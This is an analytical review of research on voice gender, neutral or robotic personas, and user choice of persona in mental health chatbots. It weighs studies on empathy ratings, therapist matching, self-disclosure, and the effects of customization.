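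In *Perception of Empathy in Mental Health Care Through Voice-Based Conversational Agent Prototypes*, Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues (2025) tested nine synthetic female voices, which gives a sense of how much voices of one gender differ. They left out male voices partly because staff at an Australian helpline thought female voices conveyed a wider range of empathy. The voices responded to a suicide helpline caller with low, medium or high empathy, and 306 psychology students in Melbourne each rated three of them. The students rated the high-empathy voices only 0.82 points higher than the low-empathy ones on a ten-point scale, and could not reliably distinguish the medium-empathy voices from either group.

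Differences between students accounted for 63% of the variation on one empathy scale and 46% on the other. Differences between voices accounted for 1.5% and 2.5%, although these two figures may leave out the planned differences in empathy, which the statistical model handled separately. Much of the variation between students could mean that some rated every voice high and others rated every voice low, so it does not necessarily support the argument for client choice that people need different voices. A student's preference for one voice over another would instead count towards the leftover variation, about 35% on the first scale and 51% on the second, which also includes random error.

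The figures also help to interpret the Chinese experiment. If voices account for 1.5% to 2.5% of the variation, two female voices picked at random will typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations. The Chinese male and female voices differed by 0.21 in competence, so that result may have nothing to do with gender. The difference in warmth, 0.40, is about twice as large and harder to explain by the luck of which two voices the researchers used. (Sanjeewa's voices all came from one program, and voices from different makers might vary more.)

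How people are asked matters too. In *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems*, Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty (2021) built four versions of a Hindi voice bot that answered questions about farming. They tested it with four women and one man in India who had little schooling and had never used a voice interface. The five ranked the two versions with cartoon faces and personal greetings highest. All of them preferred Rani, the female one, to the otherwise identical male Raju, saying her voice was more pleasant and easier to understand.

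However, when they rated their trust after each conversation, they gave a low score whenever the bot had misunderstood them, regardless of the version. Five people are too few to establish a preference for female voices, and farming has little in common with depression. But people who compare voices side by side will naturally talk about gender and greetings, while people in the middle of a conversation may care mostly about whether the bot understands them. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2021, so bots now misunderstand fewer clients, and the voice may matter more than it did in this test.

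The remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in the participants and topics. New mothers answering questions about their recovery have a reason to prefer a woman, and that reason doesn't apply to computer science students hearing about gratitude journals. A client's depression may be closer to either case, depending on its cause.

### What human therapy suggests

None of these experiments measured recovery, but research on therapists can test both rules against it. Bowman and colleagues (2001), in *Psychotherapy length of stay and outcome*, pooled 64 published and unpublished studies and found that the therapist's sex was a poor predictor of outcome for both male and female clients. Clients should have done better with therapists of their own sex if matching helped much, or with female therapists if everyone responded to a woman's care.

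Schmalbach and colleagues found a similar result when they interviewed 1,212 people in Germany by telephone about their past or current therapy. Participants rated their quality of life on a scale from 1 ("a lot better") to 4 ("worse"). Among those who had cognitive behavioral therapy, women averaged 1.87 with a female therapist and 1.92 with a male one, while men averaged 1.98 with a male therapist and 2.11 with a female one. Both sexes did slightly better with a therapist of their own sex, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

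In psychodynamic therapy, which explores how past relationships shape present ones, the researchers found a trend in favor of women seeing female therapists, but no significant effect of matching overall. Matching might matter more there because client and therapist discuss their own relationship as part of the therapy. Many mental health apps are based on cognitive behavioral therapy instead, so there is less reason to expect a benefit from matching in those apps.

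The German survey excluded anyone who had been in therapy for less than three months, so it missed people who gave up early because they couldn't talk to their therapist. That omission matters for approachability, and the evidence on dropout differs from the survey's findings. According to an article in Psychiatric Times, women stayed longer with female therapists, and men were more likely to leave when their therapist was male.

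Female therapists may lose fewer clients because of how they conduct therapy. *Effects of sex and gender in ten types of psychotherapy* reports that they intervened more empathically, while male therapists used more confrontational techniques. If that explains the difference in dropout, a designer can write an empathic script and give it to any voice. The Chinese mothers' response to the more emotional script also suggests that wording can produce much of the effect.

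Matching clients and therapists by race seems to matter less the closer the measure is to recovery. In *Racial/Ethnic Matching of Clients and Therapists in Mental Health Services*, Cabral and Smith (2011) found that people had a moderately strong preference for a therapist of their own race or ethnicity (d = 0.63 across 52 studies). Clients also saw such therapists somewhat more favorably (d = 0.32). But clients' outcomes were hardly any better (d = 0.09), a difference of less than half a point on the PHQ-9 if its standard deviation is five points.

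Matching could still help people start therapy and come back. The Psychiatric Times article reports that black clients were more likely than white clients to drop out after the first session, but only if they had a therapist of another race. Feijóo-García and colleagues describe two studies that support matching by gender. In one, by Zane and Ku, 110 Asian American students listened to a recording of a counselor and disclosed more if the counselor shared their gender. In the other, Bhati followed 92 adults in therapy for 15 weeks and found a stronger alliance in the 49 pairs that shared a gender. A client who leaves after one session is left out of comparisons of people who completed treatment, so the studies of outcomes could miss the main benefit of a good match.

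### Men as the deciding case

Men's responses vary with the method, and different men have given different answers to the same question. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Gender effect in human–machine communication*, showed 31 Chinese students pictures of robot-like men and women and asked which shopping chatbots they would use. Both sexes were more willing to use the female ones. The male students' brain activity suggested that they paid more attention to the male faces, so people can pay more attention to one kind of face and still prefer another.

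| Men studied | Result | Rule it favors |
|---|---|---|
| 281 Florida students designing an agent | 62% designed a male one | Matching |
| 39 Clemson students choosing a virtual coach | 79.5% chose a male one | Matching |
| 61 South African men choosing an HIV counselor | 34 chose a man, 27 a woman | Matching, but only just |
| 2,002 Australian men asked about therapists | 19.1% preferred a man, 20.4% a woman | Neither |
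| 17 Chinese students rating shopping chatbots | Readier to use female ones | Female voice for everyone |
| Male therapy patients in the Psychiatric Times article | More likely to leave a male therapist | Female voice for everyone |

Men who create or pick an agent tend to make it male, most clearly at American universities. Men who are given an agent or therapist show no such tendency, and sometimes do better with women. Some men may choose a male figure because it seems the natural choice, then find a woman just as easy to talk to. This is a guess, because the samples also differ in age, country and subject, which could explain the contrast. It is worth testing, because a menu of voices could lead some men away from the one that would keep them talking. On the present evidence, a designer can give women a female voice with modest confidence but has no reliable rule for men.

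### The stereotype objection

Critics of the female default, including UNESCO in a 2019 report, say it reinforces a stereotype. Assistants that follow orders already tend to have female voices. A mental health chatbot with a patient woman's voice would also suggest that listening to other people's troubles is women's work.

Testing voices on clients could reinforce the expectation that women provide care, even if designers follow the data honestly. If clients prefer a female voice because of that expectation, designers will choose one, and clients will then hear another female voice in a caring role.

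Designers can reply that their duty to people who come to the app in distress comes before correcting a stereotype. Most psychologists in Australia, Britain and the United States are women, so a female voice is also realistic for a therapist. That role carries authority because it involves explaining depression and suggesting treatment, whereas a home voice assistant carries out simple commands such as setting a kitchen timer.

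The strength of the reply depends on the evidence that a female voice helps. So far, that evidence is mostly somewhat higher ratings for warmth, which a better script can also raise. For most clients, a designer could use a male voice, or alternate male and female voices among new clients, with little disadvantage.

A single voice for everybody would be a problem mainly for a few people, such as a woman who has come to talk about being assaulted by a man. She may close the app when she hears a male voice, and the designer couldn't tell why from average ratings or return rates. Some clients will find a woman's voice just as hard to bear, but they are probably fewer, since men commit most sexual assaults. If a designer has to pick one voice, this is a stronger reason to make it female than the belief that women sound warmer.

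## The case for a neutral or openly artificial agent

A designer who can't decide between a male and a female voice could use neither. The agent could be a cartoon robot, a penguin, a text chat with a plain icon, or a voice that listeners can't identify as a man's or a woman's. Two arguments support this. Depressed people may confide in a machine because it can't think badly of them. If so, every human trait could weaken that advantage. Also, a female-voiced agent that is always available and never impatient may teach users to expect the same of women.

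The two arguments support slightly different agents. Worries about judgment are a reason to make the agent seem less like a person. To address worries about stereotypes, it only has to not seem like a woman, so a warm, entirely human-sounding voice of uncertain gender would be enough.

### Confiding in something that can't judge

People were more honest with computers than with interviewers long before chatbots could hold a conversation. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1973 study in which people answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly on a computer than with traditional methods, and liked the assessment better. The advantage is largest when the information is illegal, unethical or shameful.

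This could be partly because nobody else is in the room and partly because nobody is judging the answers as they come. One survey technique separates the two by having the interviewer ask a question aloud while the respondent writes the answer on paper and seals it in an envelope. People are more honest this way, even though the interviewer is sitting there and someone will read the answer later, so judgment in the moment seems to matter a good deal.

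A lifelike agent could bring back the feeling of being judged if people react to it as they would to a person. Jonathan Gratch said in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *New Scientist Features ICT Advances Using Virtual Humans for Mental Health* (2015) that facing a human makes people more likely to cooperate but also to feel judged. Gratch and colleagues also mention a study by Vardoulakis in which patients talked repeatedly to either a virtual human or a text-based system. Over time, patients slanted their answers to make a good impression more with the virtual human and less with the text-based system. This is a reason to prefer plain text for an app that clients may use for months.

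Gratch, Lucas and their colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for their own experiment. Each had a spoken interview with a virtual woman on a screen, who nodded, smiled and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that". She asked where they were from, then about sleep and other symptoms, and finally what they were most proud of. The researchers told some participants that software controlled her and others that a person in another room did, while watching and listening to them. They varied whether software or a person actually controlled her independently of what they told participants.

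People who believed they were talking to software were less afraid of being judged, and made less effort to look good, than those who believed a person was in control. Their fear scores averaged 16.5, compared with 18.6 for the other group, on a scale that would run from 8 to 40 if the researchers kept all eight items of the original questionnaire. Whether a person or a program was actually in control made no difference to either measure. One participant who thought people were listening complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

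The effect on fear was probably smaller than the reported d of 0.75, since the paper's averages and test statistic both imply about 0.39. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the participants, mostly for answering incorrectly when asked who had controlled the interviewer. Skeptical people may differ from trusting ones, so the two groups were no longer strictly random. This version of the study used only self-reports, but in the journal version, published the same year, outside observers also rated participants who believed software controlled the interviewer as more willing to disclose.

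The experiment is good evidence for telling clients that no human is listening, but not for making the agent look or sound like a machine, because everyone talked to the same human-looking female agent. Kang and Gratch, in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, also concluded that virtual humans can get socially anxious people to disclose more than human interviewers do, but their agents had human faces too.

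### A woman, a robot and a circle

In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023), Anna Stock, Stephan Schlögl and Aleksander Groth had 178 people answer a text chatbot's questions online. The chatbot appeared at random as a stylized photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a filled circle. All questions were optional, and the researchers measured how long and how revealing the answers were.

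People gave the woman longer and deeper answers, especially when the chatbot asked about their greatest fear. They also seemed most evasive with the robot, where 15.15% skipped a question or gave an empty answer, compared with 11.54% for the circle and 10% for the woman. Those percentages fit groups of 66, 52 and 60 people, or 10 evasive people with the robot and 6 in each of the other groups. A difference of four people is too small to show that robots put anyone off, so the longer answers about fear are better evidence.

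These results go against the idea that human traits remove a machine's advantage, though they fit the interview experiment well. A client may disclose most to an agent that has a human face and is known to be software. But the Yonsei study of counseling chatbots found that a visual cue reduced self-disclosure, so the benefit of a face remains uncertain. Stock's team also used only a woman's photo, so people may have opened up to a human face or specifically to a female one. Testing a man's photo as well would have helped to separate these explanations.

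### What UNESCO recommended

The best-known case against female assistants is UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*, named after the reply Siri once gave to users who called it a sexist name. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, argued that an assistant with a woman's voice, which obeys every command and answers abuse with a joke, presents women as eager to please and willing to put up with mistreatment.

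UNESCO recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and explore whether a "neutral machine gender" was feasible. It also recommended that they program assistants to discourage insults, make it easier for users to switch between assistants, and have assistants announce at the start of a conversation that they are not human. So UNESCO objected more to the female default than to female voices.

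The argument assumes that users think of the assistant as a woman, get used to how it behaves, and then expect the same from real women. There is some evidence that a gender-ambiguous voice makes the first step less likely. *Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Torre and colleagues in which such a voice made people less likely to give a robot a gender, even when it had stereotypically male or female features. In another, people who heard an ambiguous voice were less likely to draw the robot as a man or a woman. Neither experiment tested whether the voice changes how people treat women, which is what the argument is about.

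Another problem is that users may want the stereotype. In an online experiment, 1,064 people tried a prototype banking chatbot with either a gender-ambiguous human face or an abstract icon. They then picked their ideal design from abstract icons and male, female and ambiguous figures. Men had a significantly stronger preference for a female-looking chatbot than women did. Asking a bank for its opening hours is very different from talking about depression, but the result suggests that, given a menu, some men would choose the female helper that UNESCO wanted to remove as the default.

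### Robots, penguins and icons

Woebot's designers avoided the problem by making it a robot, and Wysa's by making it a penguin. Nobody could mistake either for a human therapist, and neither has a human body to suggest an age, race or gender. Some clients may find such an agent easier to deal with than a person. Catania, Spitale and Garzotto's 2021 review, *Conversational Agents in Therapeutic Interventions for Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, covers spoken agents for people with conditions such as autism and cites several studies in which users found the agents more predictable and "safer" than other people.

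People can also feel some affection for a chatbot presented as a robot. Woebot's makers reported in 2021 that people who had used it for less than a week rated their bond with it about as highly as clients in other studies rated theirs with human therapists. The study did not compare Woebot with a human-looking version, and users who disliked robots could have left before answering the questionnaire.

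Users can still assign a gender to a penguin chatbot because of its name or way of talking. *Breaking the Binary* (De Cet, Obaid and Torre, 2025), a review of 36 studies, cites the researcher Selina Sutton's argument that agents can't be entirely neutral because people assign a gender wherever they notice human traits. An abstract icon with a made-up name gives them fewer such traits if the agent only types, but an agent that speaks also needs a voice.

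### Building a voice between male and female

The simplest way to make a gender-ambiguous voice is to shift an ordinary voice toward the boundary between typical male and female pitch, roughly 170 hertz. In *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices*, Koutsogiannaki, Mc Dowall and Agiomyrgiannakis (2024) did this with two synthetic male voices. They raised Taylor from 140 hertz by three semitones and James from 132 hertz by four. Each semitone raises the pitch by about 6%, so both voices ended up near 166 hertz.

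Raising the pitch worked poorly for James. When 35 listeners had to call each voice male or female, their answers for the higher-pitched James did not differ significantly from those for ordinary male voices, because his resonance and way of speaking still sounded like a man's. The researchers then made a second version of James and Taylor from recordings of a female synthetic voice. They gave the recordings James's or Taylor's timbre, kept the female voice's rhythm and melody, and raised the pitch as before. Listeners' answers for these versions differed clearly from those for both male and female voices.

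A more elaborate method is to build new voices from many speakers. Markopoulos, Maniati and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices*, trained a speech program on 1,391 hours of recordings from 1,196 people. The program describes each voice with 256 numbers, which the researchers condensed until they could plot the speakers on a flat map. Men and women formed two almost separate clouds. To find promising spots between them, the researchers scored each point by

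(smaller density)² / larger density,

where the two densities measure how crowded the point is with men and with women. If both are 0.4, the score is 0.4. If one is 0.4 and the other 0.1, it falls to 0.025. A point with hardly any speakers nearby also scores low, because the program would have little to go on there.

The team made ten voices from points along the best path, each chosen for its ambiguity, and tested them on 114 listeners in five languages. Five sounded more ambiguous than a plain average of all the speakers, but listeners heard three of the others as certainly or probably male and one as probably female.

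A third approach is to base the voice on non-binary people. In 2020 the consulting firm Accenture and the speech company CereProc introduced Sam, according to PinkNews' *Worlds’ first non-binary voice assistant is here to take on Siri* (2020). The developers used data from non-binary people and revised the voice in response to their feedback. Accenture (2021) says Sam's speech patterns and intonation set it apart, as well as its pitch. Sam is meant to represent a group of people whom assistants had ignored, whereas a neutral voice is meant to keep gender out of the conversation.

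Gender-neutral voices are still rare on the market. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) describes a commercial platform that sells "flirty" and "submissive" voices, half of them male and half female. The researchers found one gender-neutral voice there, an ageless being called "The abyssal echo", which would probably not suit a depressed client.

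### An ambiguous voice may still sound like a man

Koutsogiannaki and colleagues give two definitions of an ambiguous voice. Under the first, a listener can't say with certainty whether the voice is male or female. Under the second, listeners as a group are equally likely to call it either. The difference matters for a mental health chatbot because a voice that splits listeners evenly may sound like a man to half the clients and like a woman to the other half, without sounding neutral to anyone. For example, Tolmeijer and colleagues counted a voice as ambiguous because 58% of listeners called it male and 42% female.

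Researchers often don't check whether listeners hear a "neutral" voice as neutral. Of the 36 studies in the review by De Cet and colleagues, 19 called their voice "gender-neutral", but only 13 of the 36 evaluated the voice itself and only 5 defined the term they used. When a study finds that people responded well to a "neutral" voice, most of them may therefore have heard it as a woman's.

### How ambiguous voices go down with listeners

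De Cet and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. In Britain, 74 men, 74 women and 74 non-binary people each rated six voices judged ambiguous in earlier tests. Each voice played a museum guide and spoke the same two sentences. The ratings here run from 0 to 6, and aversion means finding a voice scary, annoying or frustrating.

| Voice | Human-likeness | Comfort | Aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
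| Sam | 1.84 | 2.55 | 4.46 |
| Can_1 | 2.09 | 3.19 | 3.94 |
| Can_2 | 2.73 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Mini | 2.75 | 3.60 | 3.92 |
| Blue | 3.38 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Fable | 5.42 | 5.00 | 2.13 |

Some ambiguous voices clearly put people off, but perhaps not because they are ambiguous. The voices ranked in the same order for comfort as for human-likeness, so listeners may have disliked robotic speech. Fable was also the only voice with a British accent, which several of the British listeners noticed. The study included no ordinary male or female voice, so it can't show whether ambiguity makes a voice less comfortable.

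Some evidence suggests that gender-ambiguous voices sound more robotic. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) reports that people heard an ambiguous assistant as more robotic than a male or female one. Markopoulos and colleagues found that their male-sounding voices seemed more natural than their ambiguous ones, and suspect that listeners call a voice unnatural partly because they can't place its gender. If they are right, better technology won't entirely fix the problem. Still, Fable's scores show that a voice can pass a test for ambiguity and sound both human and pleasant.

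Non-binary listeners, who might have the most to gain from an ambiguous voice, trusted the six voices less than men and women did. The paper's abstract says that telling them the voices were ambiguous made them more critical, but its statistics suggest the opposite, with the lowest trust and the highest aversion among non-binary people who had not been told. Yet in a survey of 1,010 people by Danielescu and colleagues, non-binary respondents rated Sam much higher for trust than a male or a female voice. Trust in Sam may have fallen as people got used to better synthetic speech. In the same survey, men mostly favored the male voice and women the female one, which supports matching the voice to their gender rather than giving them a neutral one.

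These listeners heard speech such as museum guides and transport announcements, often for about ten seconds, and none of them was confiding in anyone. A slightly strange voice may bother people less once they are absorbed in a conversation, or more when they mention something painful.

### What a neutral agent leaves out

A chatbot with a neutral voice can also give gender-biased advice. In the master's thesis *Cyborg Knowledge Production with an AI Psychologist*, Wylde (2025) interviewed AI Psychologist, a character on Character.AI, and concluded that its gender-neutral answers reproduced a psychology built around men. Advice to stay calm and talk things through with an angry partner, for example, could be reasonable for most people but dangerous for a woman whose partner beats her. Wylde studied only one character and used ChatGPT to help with the analysis, so the thesis can't show how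 common the problem is. A chatbot with a female voice and the same script would have the same problem. The solution is to let the agent ask about the client's situation and take it into account.

Removing gender from the voice creates a different problem for clients who need a voice of a particular gender, such as a woman who has been assaulted by a man. A text-only chatbot with a penguin persona would at least spare her a man's voice. An ambiguous voice might not, because many listeners hear it as male. If she did too, it would be worse for her than the female voice it replaced.

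Supporters of neutrality can answer that they only want to change the default, so that the client starts with a neutral agent and can switch to a woman's, a man's or a non-binary voice. De Cet and colleagues similarly argue that designers should make gender less prominent instead of trying to eliminate it. In *An inclusive approach to creating a palette of synthetic voices*, Szekely and Hope (2024) went further and used recordings of 14 transgender and non-binary speakers to build a range of adjustable voices, since no single voice could represent them all.

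People who speak through a device don't always have a suitable voice to choose. In a survey described in *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), the eight non-binary users rated their voices about one point lower on a five-point scale than the 45 men and women did. Some of the non-binary users had settled for a child's voice because it was the closest to neutral. These users were choosing a voice to speak with, which probably matters more to them than a chatbot's voice does to its clients.

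If clients can change the chatbot's persona from a menu, the remaining dispute is over the default. A robot or animal character that communicates by text and says no human is reading seems safer than an ambiguous voice. It doesn't depend on how each listener hears a borderline pitch, and hesitant clients don't have to choose a voice before their first message. But if the result from Stock's team holds up, clients may give it shorter answers than they would give a chatbot with a woman's photo. Clients who want to talk aloud will still need a voice, so the designer has to pick one or ask them.

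## Whether choosing itself brings a benefit

Suppose an app offers a menu of voices, and clients who pick an older woman's voice trust it more than clients who were assigned it. They may trust it because it suits them, in which case they would have trusted it just as much if the app had assigned it to them. This is the benefit of fit. Picking the voice may also have increased their trust, because people tend to value things they have controlled or worked on. Or the difference may come from selection. Everyone who picked the voice already favored it, while some of those assigned it would have preferred another, and people who favor such a voice may also be more trusting in general. Selection can make a menu look useful even if the menu helps nobody.

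A designer would respond differently to each explanation. If fit matters, asking about the client's age or past therapy might work as well as a menu. If the act of choosing matters, clients need a real choice, and even those with no preference could benefit from it. If selection effects account for the whole difference, the designer can leave the menu out.

Most therapy trials on preferences, including many that produced the most cited figures, don't separate these effects. The few experiments on chatbots come a little closer to separating them.

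### One chatbot in four roles

The best support for offering a choice comes from a Zurich study, *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles* (Nißen, Rüegger and colleagues, 2022). In July 2017, the researchers recruited 251 German speakers aged 19 to 65 from an online panel to try a prototype chatbot that coached people in changing their personality. The chatbot communicated only in text and offered ready-made answers to click on. The researchers rewrote its script for four roles but kept the coaching program the same.

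| Role | How it presented itself | Chosen by (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | "PersonalityCoach", with a university logo and an impersonal style | 8 |
| Expert | "Dr. Change", a psychotherapist who used formal German and technical terms | 8 |
| Peer | "Milo" or "Mila", a former participant who used first names, emojis and jokes | 29 |
| Inner voice | "MySelfCoach", which imitated a conversation with oneself | 4 |

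The researchers assigned 202 participants one of these roles at random and let the other 49, also picked at random, read all four descriptions and choose. The chatbot then acted out the first two days and the last day of the program, which took about 16 minutes on average. Afterward, participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot, their bond with it, and whether they would use it.

Among the 202 who had no choice, the role made no difference on average. Nißen and colleagues measured effects with partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. It was 0.008 for the chatbot's role, compared with 0.103 for the participant's age and 0.048 for the participant's gender. Women reported a bond 0.45 points stronger than men did, whichever role they had. (The paper's abstract gives larger effect sizes for age and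 gender, but the ones in the results tables match the test statistics.)

Age also changed how people reacted to the roles, with an effect size of 0.040. Participants aged 40 or over reported a stronger bond with the inner voice than younger participants did, by 1.19 points. Younger participants were more willing to use the expert, by 0.81 points. Nißen and colleagues suggest that younger people valued guidance from an authority, while older people could draw more on their own experience.

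The lack of an overall effect is weaker evidence about warmth than it seems, because participants noticed that the roles differed in jokes, emojis and small talk but did not notice a difference in empathy. A role that came across as kinder might have done better.

Of the people who could choose, 59% chose the peer. Almost nobody chose the inner voice, even though older participants who were randomly assigned it had liked it. Its description mentioned "simulated inner dialogues", which may have put off some people who would have liked using it. The choices also add to the evidence that men's preferences are hard to predict. Excluding the institution, which had no gender, 16 of 19 women chose a female figure, while 10 of 22 men chose a male one.

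The result in favor of choice comes from comparing people who chose the peer with people who got it at random. Those who chose it rated their bond with it at 5.28 on average (standard deviation 0.89), compared with 4.54 (1.10) for the others. They also felt 1.61 points closer to it and were 1.29 points more willing to use it. Across the three ratings, the effect size for choice was 0.198, far larger than for role or age. Nißen and colleagues conclude that even simple options are worth the extra effort.

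At least disappointment probably doesn't explain the gap, because people who got the peer at random read a description of that role only.

### How much selection could explain

The researchers randomly assigned the 251 participants to a group that could choose or a group that couldn't, so the two groups should have been alike. But they compared only the people who used the peer, because too few had chosen the other roles. The 29 people who chose the peer had all preferred it to three alternatives. The people who were randomly given the peer, about 52 judging by the test statistics, must have included some who would have picked Dr. Change.

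The spread of the ratings gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose 59% of the people who got the peer at random would have chosen it, as in the other group. Suppose also that ratings vary equally among these would-be choosers and among the rest, with the standard deviation of 0.89 found in people who did choose the peer. The ratings of the whole group then vary more than that only because the two kinds of people have different averages. If D is the gap between those averages, then

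1.10² = 0.89² + 0.59 × 0.41 × D²

The left side is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the whole group. The right side adds the variance within each kind of person to the extra variance from mixing them. Subtracting 0.79 from 1.21 leaves 0.42, and dividing by 0.242 gives D² = 1.73, so D is about 1.31 points.

People who would not choose make up 41% of the group and rate their bond 1.31 points lower on average than the would-be choosers. The would-be choosers' average is therefore 0.41 × 1.31 = 0.54 points above that of the whole group, so they would have rated their bond at about 5.08 without choosing anything. On these assumptions, selection explains 0.54 of the 0.74-point difference, leaving 0.20 for the act of choosing.

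This is an upper limit under these assumptions, because it attributes all the extra variation to selection. In groups this small, one standard deviation could easily be 0.2 larger than another by chance, and then selection might explain much less. The share of would-be choosers is also uncertain, since only 49 people had a choice. Selection could explain 0.71 points, nearly the whole difference, if that share were 45%, and 0.39 points if it were 73%.

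The results for the 202 people without a choice suggest it is less likely that people who would have chosen the peer rated it higher because it was the role they wanted. Suppose getting the preferred role added 1.31 points, whichever role it was. About 59% of the people randomly given the peer would have wanted it, but only 16% of those given the expert would have wanted the expert. The peer should then have scored about 0.56 points higher than the expert (0.43 × 1.31). With about 50 people in each role, a difference that large would probably have shown up, but the experiment found none.

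People who like a friendly peer may instead rate any chatbot higher, which would fit the lack of a difference between the roles. So if selection has a large effect here, the effect probably comes mostly from generous raters, who would have been about as happy with Dr. Change.

Nißen and colleagues report the comparison between people with and without a choice only for the peer role. They could have made a fairer comparison between all 49 people who had a choice and all 202 who did not, whichever role they ended up with. This would remove the selection bias from people choosing their own role, and it could reliably detect an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations. It would not separate any effect of choosing from any effect of getting a role that fits, but a menu offers clients both together.

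### Picking from a list or making something

There are good theoretical reasons to expect a benefit from choosing. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, mention the "IKEA effect", in which people value a thing more after putting work into it. They also cite self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they feel in control of what they do. Both suggest that more involvement should bring a larger benefit. Clicking on a voice takes a few seconds, so it may not be enough to make a chatbot feel like the user's own.

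Brandt and Wang had 162 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. One group saw no picture of it. Another picked one of seven cartoon animals to represent it. A third described a character in words, such as a wise old owl with reading glasses, and an image generator drew it. People who had created a character rated their rapport with the chatbot at 3.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.53 for those who had picked an animal.

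However, neither group differed significantly from people who saw no picture, whose ratings fell in between. People who chose from a list, as they would with a voice menu, gave slightly lower ratings than people who had nothing to choose, though that could be chance. Rapport was the only one of seven outcomes on which the three groups clearly differed. The probability of a result like this if the picture made no difference (the P value) was .013, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if rapport had been the only outcome tested.

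One possible explanation from the chat logs is that people who had picked an animal talked more about the AI itself, and such conversations tended to go with lower rapport. Brandt and Wang think that making a character turns people from evaluators into co-creators. But people who can describe any creature will also get one that suits them better than if they had to pick from seven. To separate the effect of being involved from the effect of a better fit, the researchers would have needed another group that got characters someone else had made.

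Other recent studies of chosen helpers have the same gap. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked people about a career worry and then generated five characters who had been through something similar. A computer science student might get a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to find a research job. Users who picked one of the five and talked to it reported more rapport than users of a plain chatbot. But none of the 170 people in the final sample were given one of these characters without choosing it, so the character's relevant life story could easily have produced the whole benefit.

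Brandt and Wang report that Vossen, in *The effect of personalizing a ChatGPT based psychotherapy conversational agent*, found that people formed a stronger therapeutic bond with a chatbot when they could personalize its avatar and personality. That is closer to a client choosing a helper for depression, but the stronger bond could come from either a better fit or the act of choosing. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people chose a chatbot's personality and afterward trusted it more than they had trusted AI in general (3.85 against 3.57). Almost any decent chatbot might have produced the same difference, since people often trust a particular product more than the technology as a whole.

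The University of Florida experiment with virtual humans was a better test of this because it randomly chose which students heard the agent they had created. Those students had worked on the agent and got the one they wanted, but they were no keener than the others to keep a gratitude journal. This counts against both fit and involvement, at least for a four-minute talk.

Researchers have made such comparisons for longer in teaching software. *The impact of learner attributes and learner choice in an agent-based environment* describes a study of 210 high-school students who learned algebra with an animated tutor. Boys had a more positive attitude to the software if they had chosen the tutor, and the opposite was true of girls. Choice had no effect on how much either group learned. If clients reacted in the same way, offering a menu would help some and put off others, and neither effect would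 be visible in the average. But liking algebra software is very different from confiding in a chatbot, and the result for girls has no obvious explanation.

### The skeptics' case

Skeptics think a mental health app works through its exercises and advice, and that the character delivering them hardly matters. The Zurich experiment partly supports this view, because four very different characters with the same coaching program got similar ratings. The 2025 Clemson trial by Six and colleagues also partly supports it, because animating the coach or letting it hold a conversation made no difference to symptoms.

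The skeptics' main evidence is an earlier trial of the same app. In *The Effect of Mental Health App Customization on Depressive Symptoms*, Six, Byrne and colleagues (2022) recruited Clemson students with at least mild symptoms of depression. In AirHeart, each student traveled by hot-air balloon to seven wonders of the world and did a therapy lesson at each. The researchers randomly gave some students a version in which they designed their avatar and balloon and saw their name on the journal. The others got a gray, featureless figure and a gray balloon. Students didn't know there were two versions.

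Of the 83 students who completed the final questionnaires after two weeks, 39 had customized the app. Depression fell in the sample as a whole, but customization made no significant difference to depression (P = .17), the number of log-ins (P = .95), anxiety or stress. Six and colleagues conclude that the therapy lessons work by themselves and that customization adds no significant benefit.

The trial is weak evidence about choosing a helper, though, because students customized an avatar of themselves. They chose how they looked in the balloon, and the app's therapy content came from the same source either way. Depression may even make people dislike seeing an avatar of themselves. Students with worse symptoms identified less with their avatars, whether or not they had designed them, and the researchers suggest self-loathing as a possible reason. A depressed client who dislikes their own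 image could still be glad to choose whom they talk to.

The trial was also small, with 83 people. Under ordinary assumptions, that is enough to reliably detect a difference of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, or three points on the depression scale. A trial this size would miss an effect as large as the one found for meeting patients' preferences in therapy (d = 0.28) about three times in four.

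The result for log-ins is even weaker. Students got $20 if they finished all seven lessons, seven journal entries and seven log-in questionnaires. They completed 6.75 lessons on average, so customization had little room to increase use. The payment, which real clients don't get, would have kept students coming back even to an avatar they disliked.

An earlier experiment did find a benefit from customization. Birk and Mandryk (2019), in *Improving the Efficacy of Cognitive Training for Digital Mental Health Interventions*, tested an exercise meant to reduce anxiety by drawing attention away from threats. A neutral face and an angry face appear on the screen for half a second, then an arrow replaces one of them and the user presses the matching key. In the real training, the arrow always replaces the neutral face, so the user learns to look at the neutral face. In the sham version, it replaces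 each face equally often.

Some participants spent at least four minutes designing an avatar, which supplied the faces used in the exercise, and the rest got a generic one. Afterward, everyone looked at gruesome photographs and rated their anxiety from 1 to 4. The analysis covered 259 people.

| Anxiety after the photographs | Real training | Sham training |
|---|---|---|
| Generic avatar | 2.60 | 2.37 |
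| Customized avatar | 2.37 | 2.55 |

People with a customized avatar were less anxious than the others in the real training but more anxious than the others in the sham version. This difference between the two kinds of training was statistically significant (P = .009) but small. Across both kinds of training, people with a customized avatar were on average about as anxious as the others. Birk and Mandryk think that customizing made people pay more attention, which helped if the exercise taught them to look away from angry faces and did harm if it kept showing them angry faces for no purpose.

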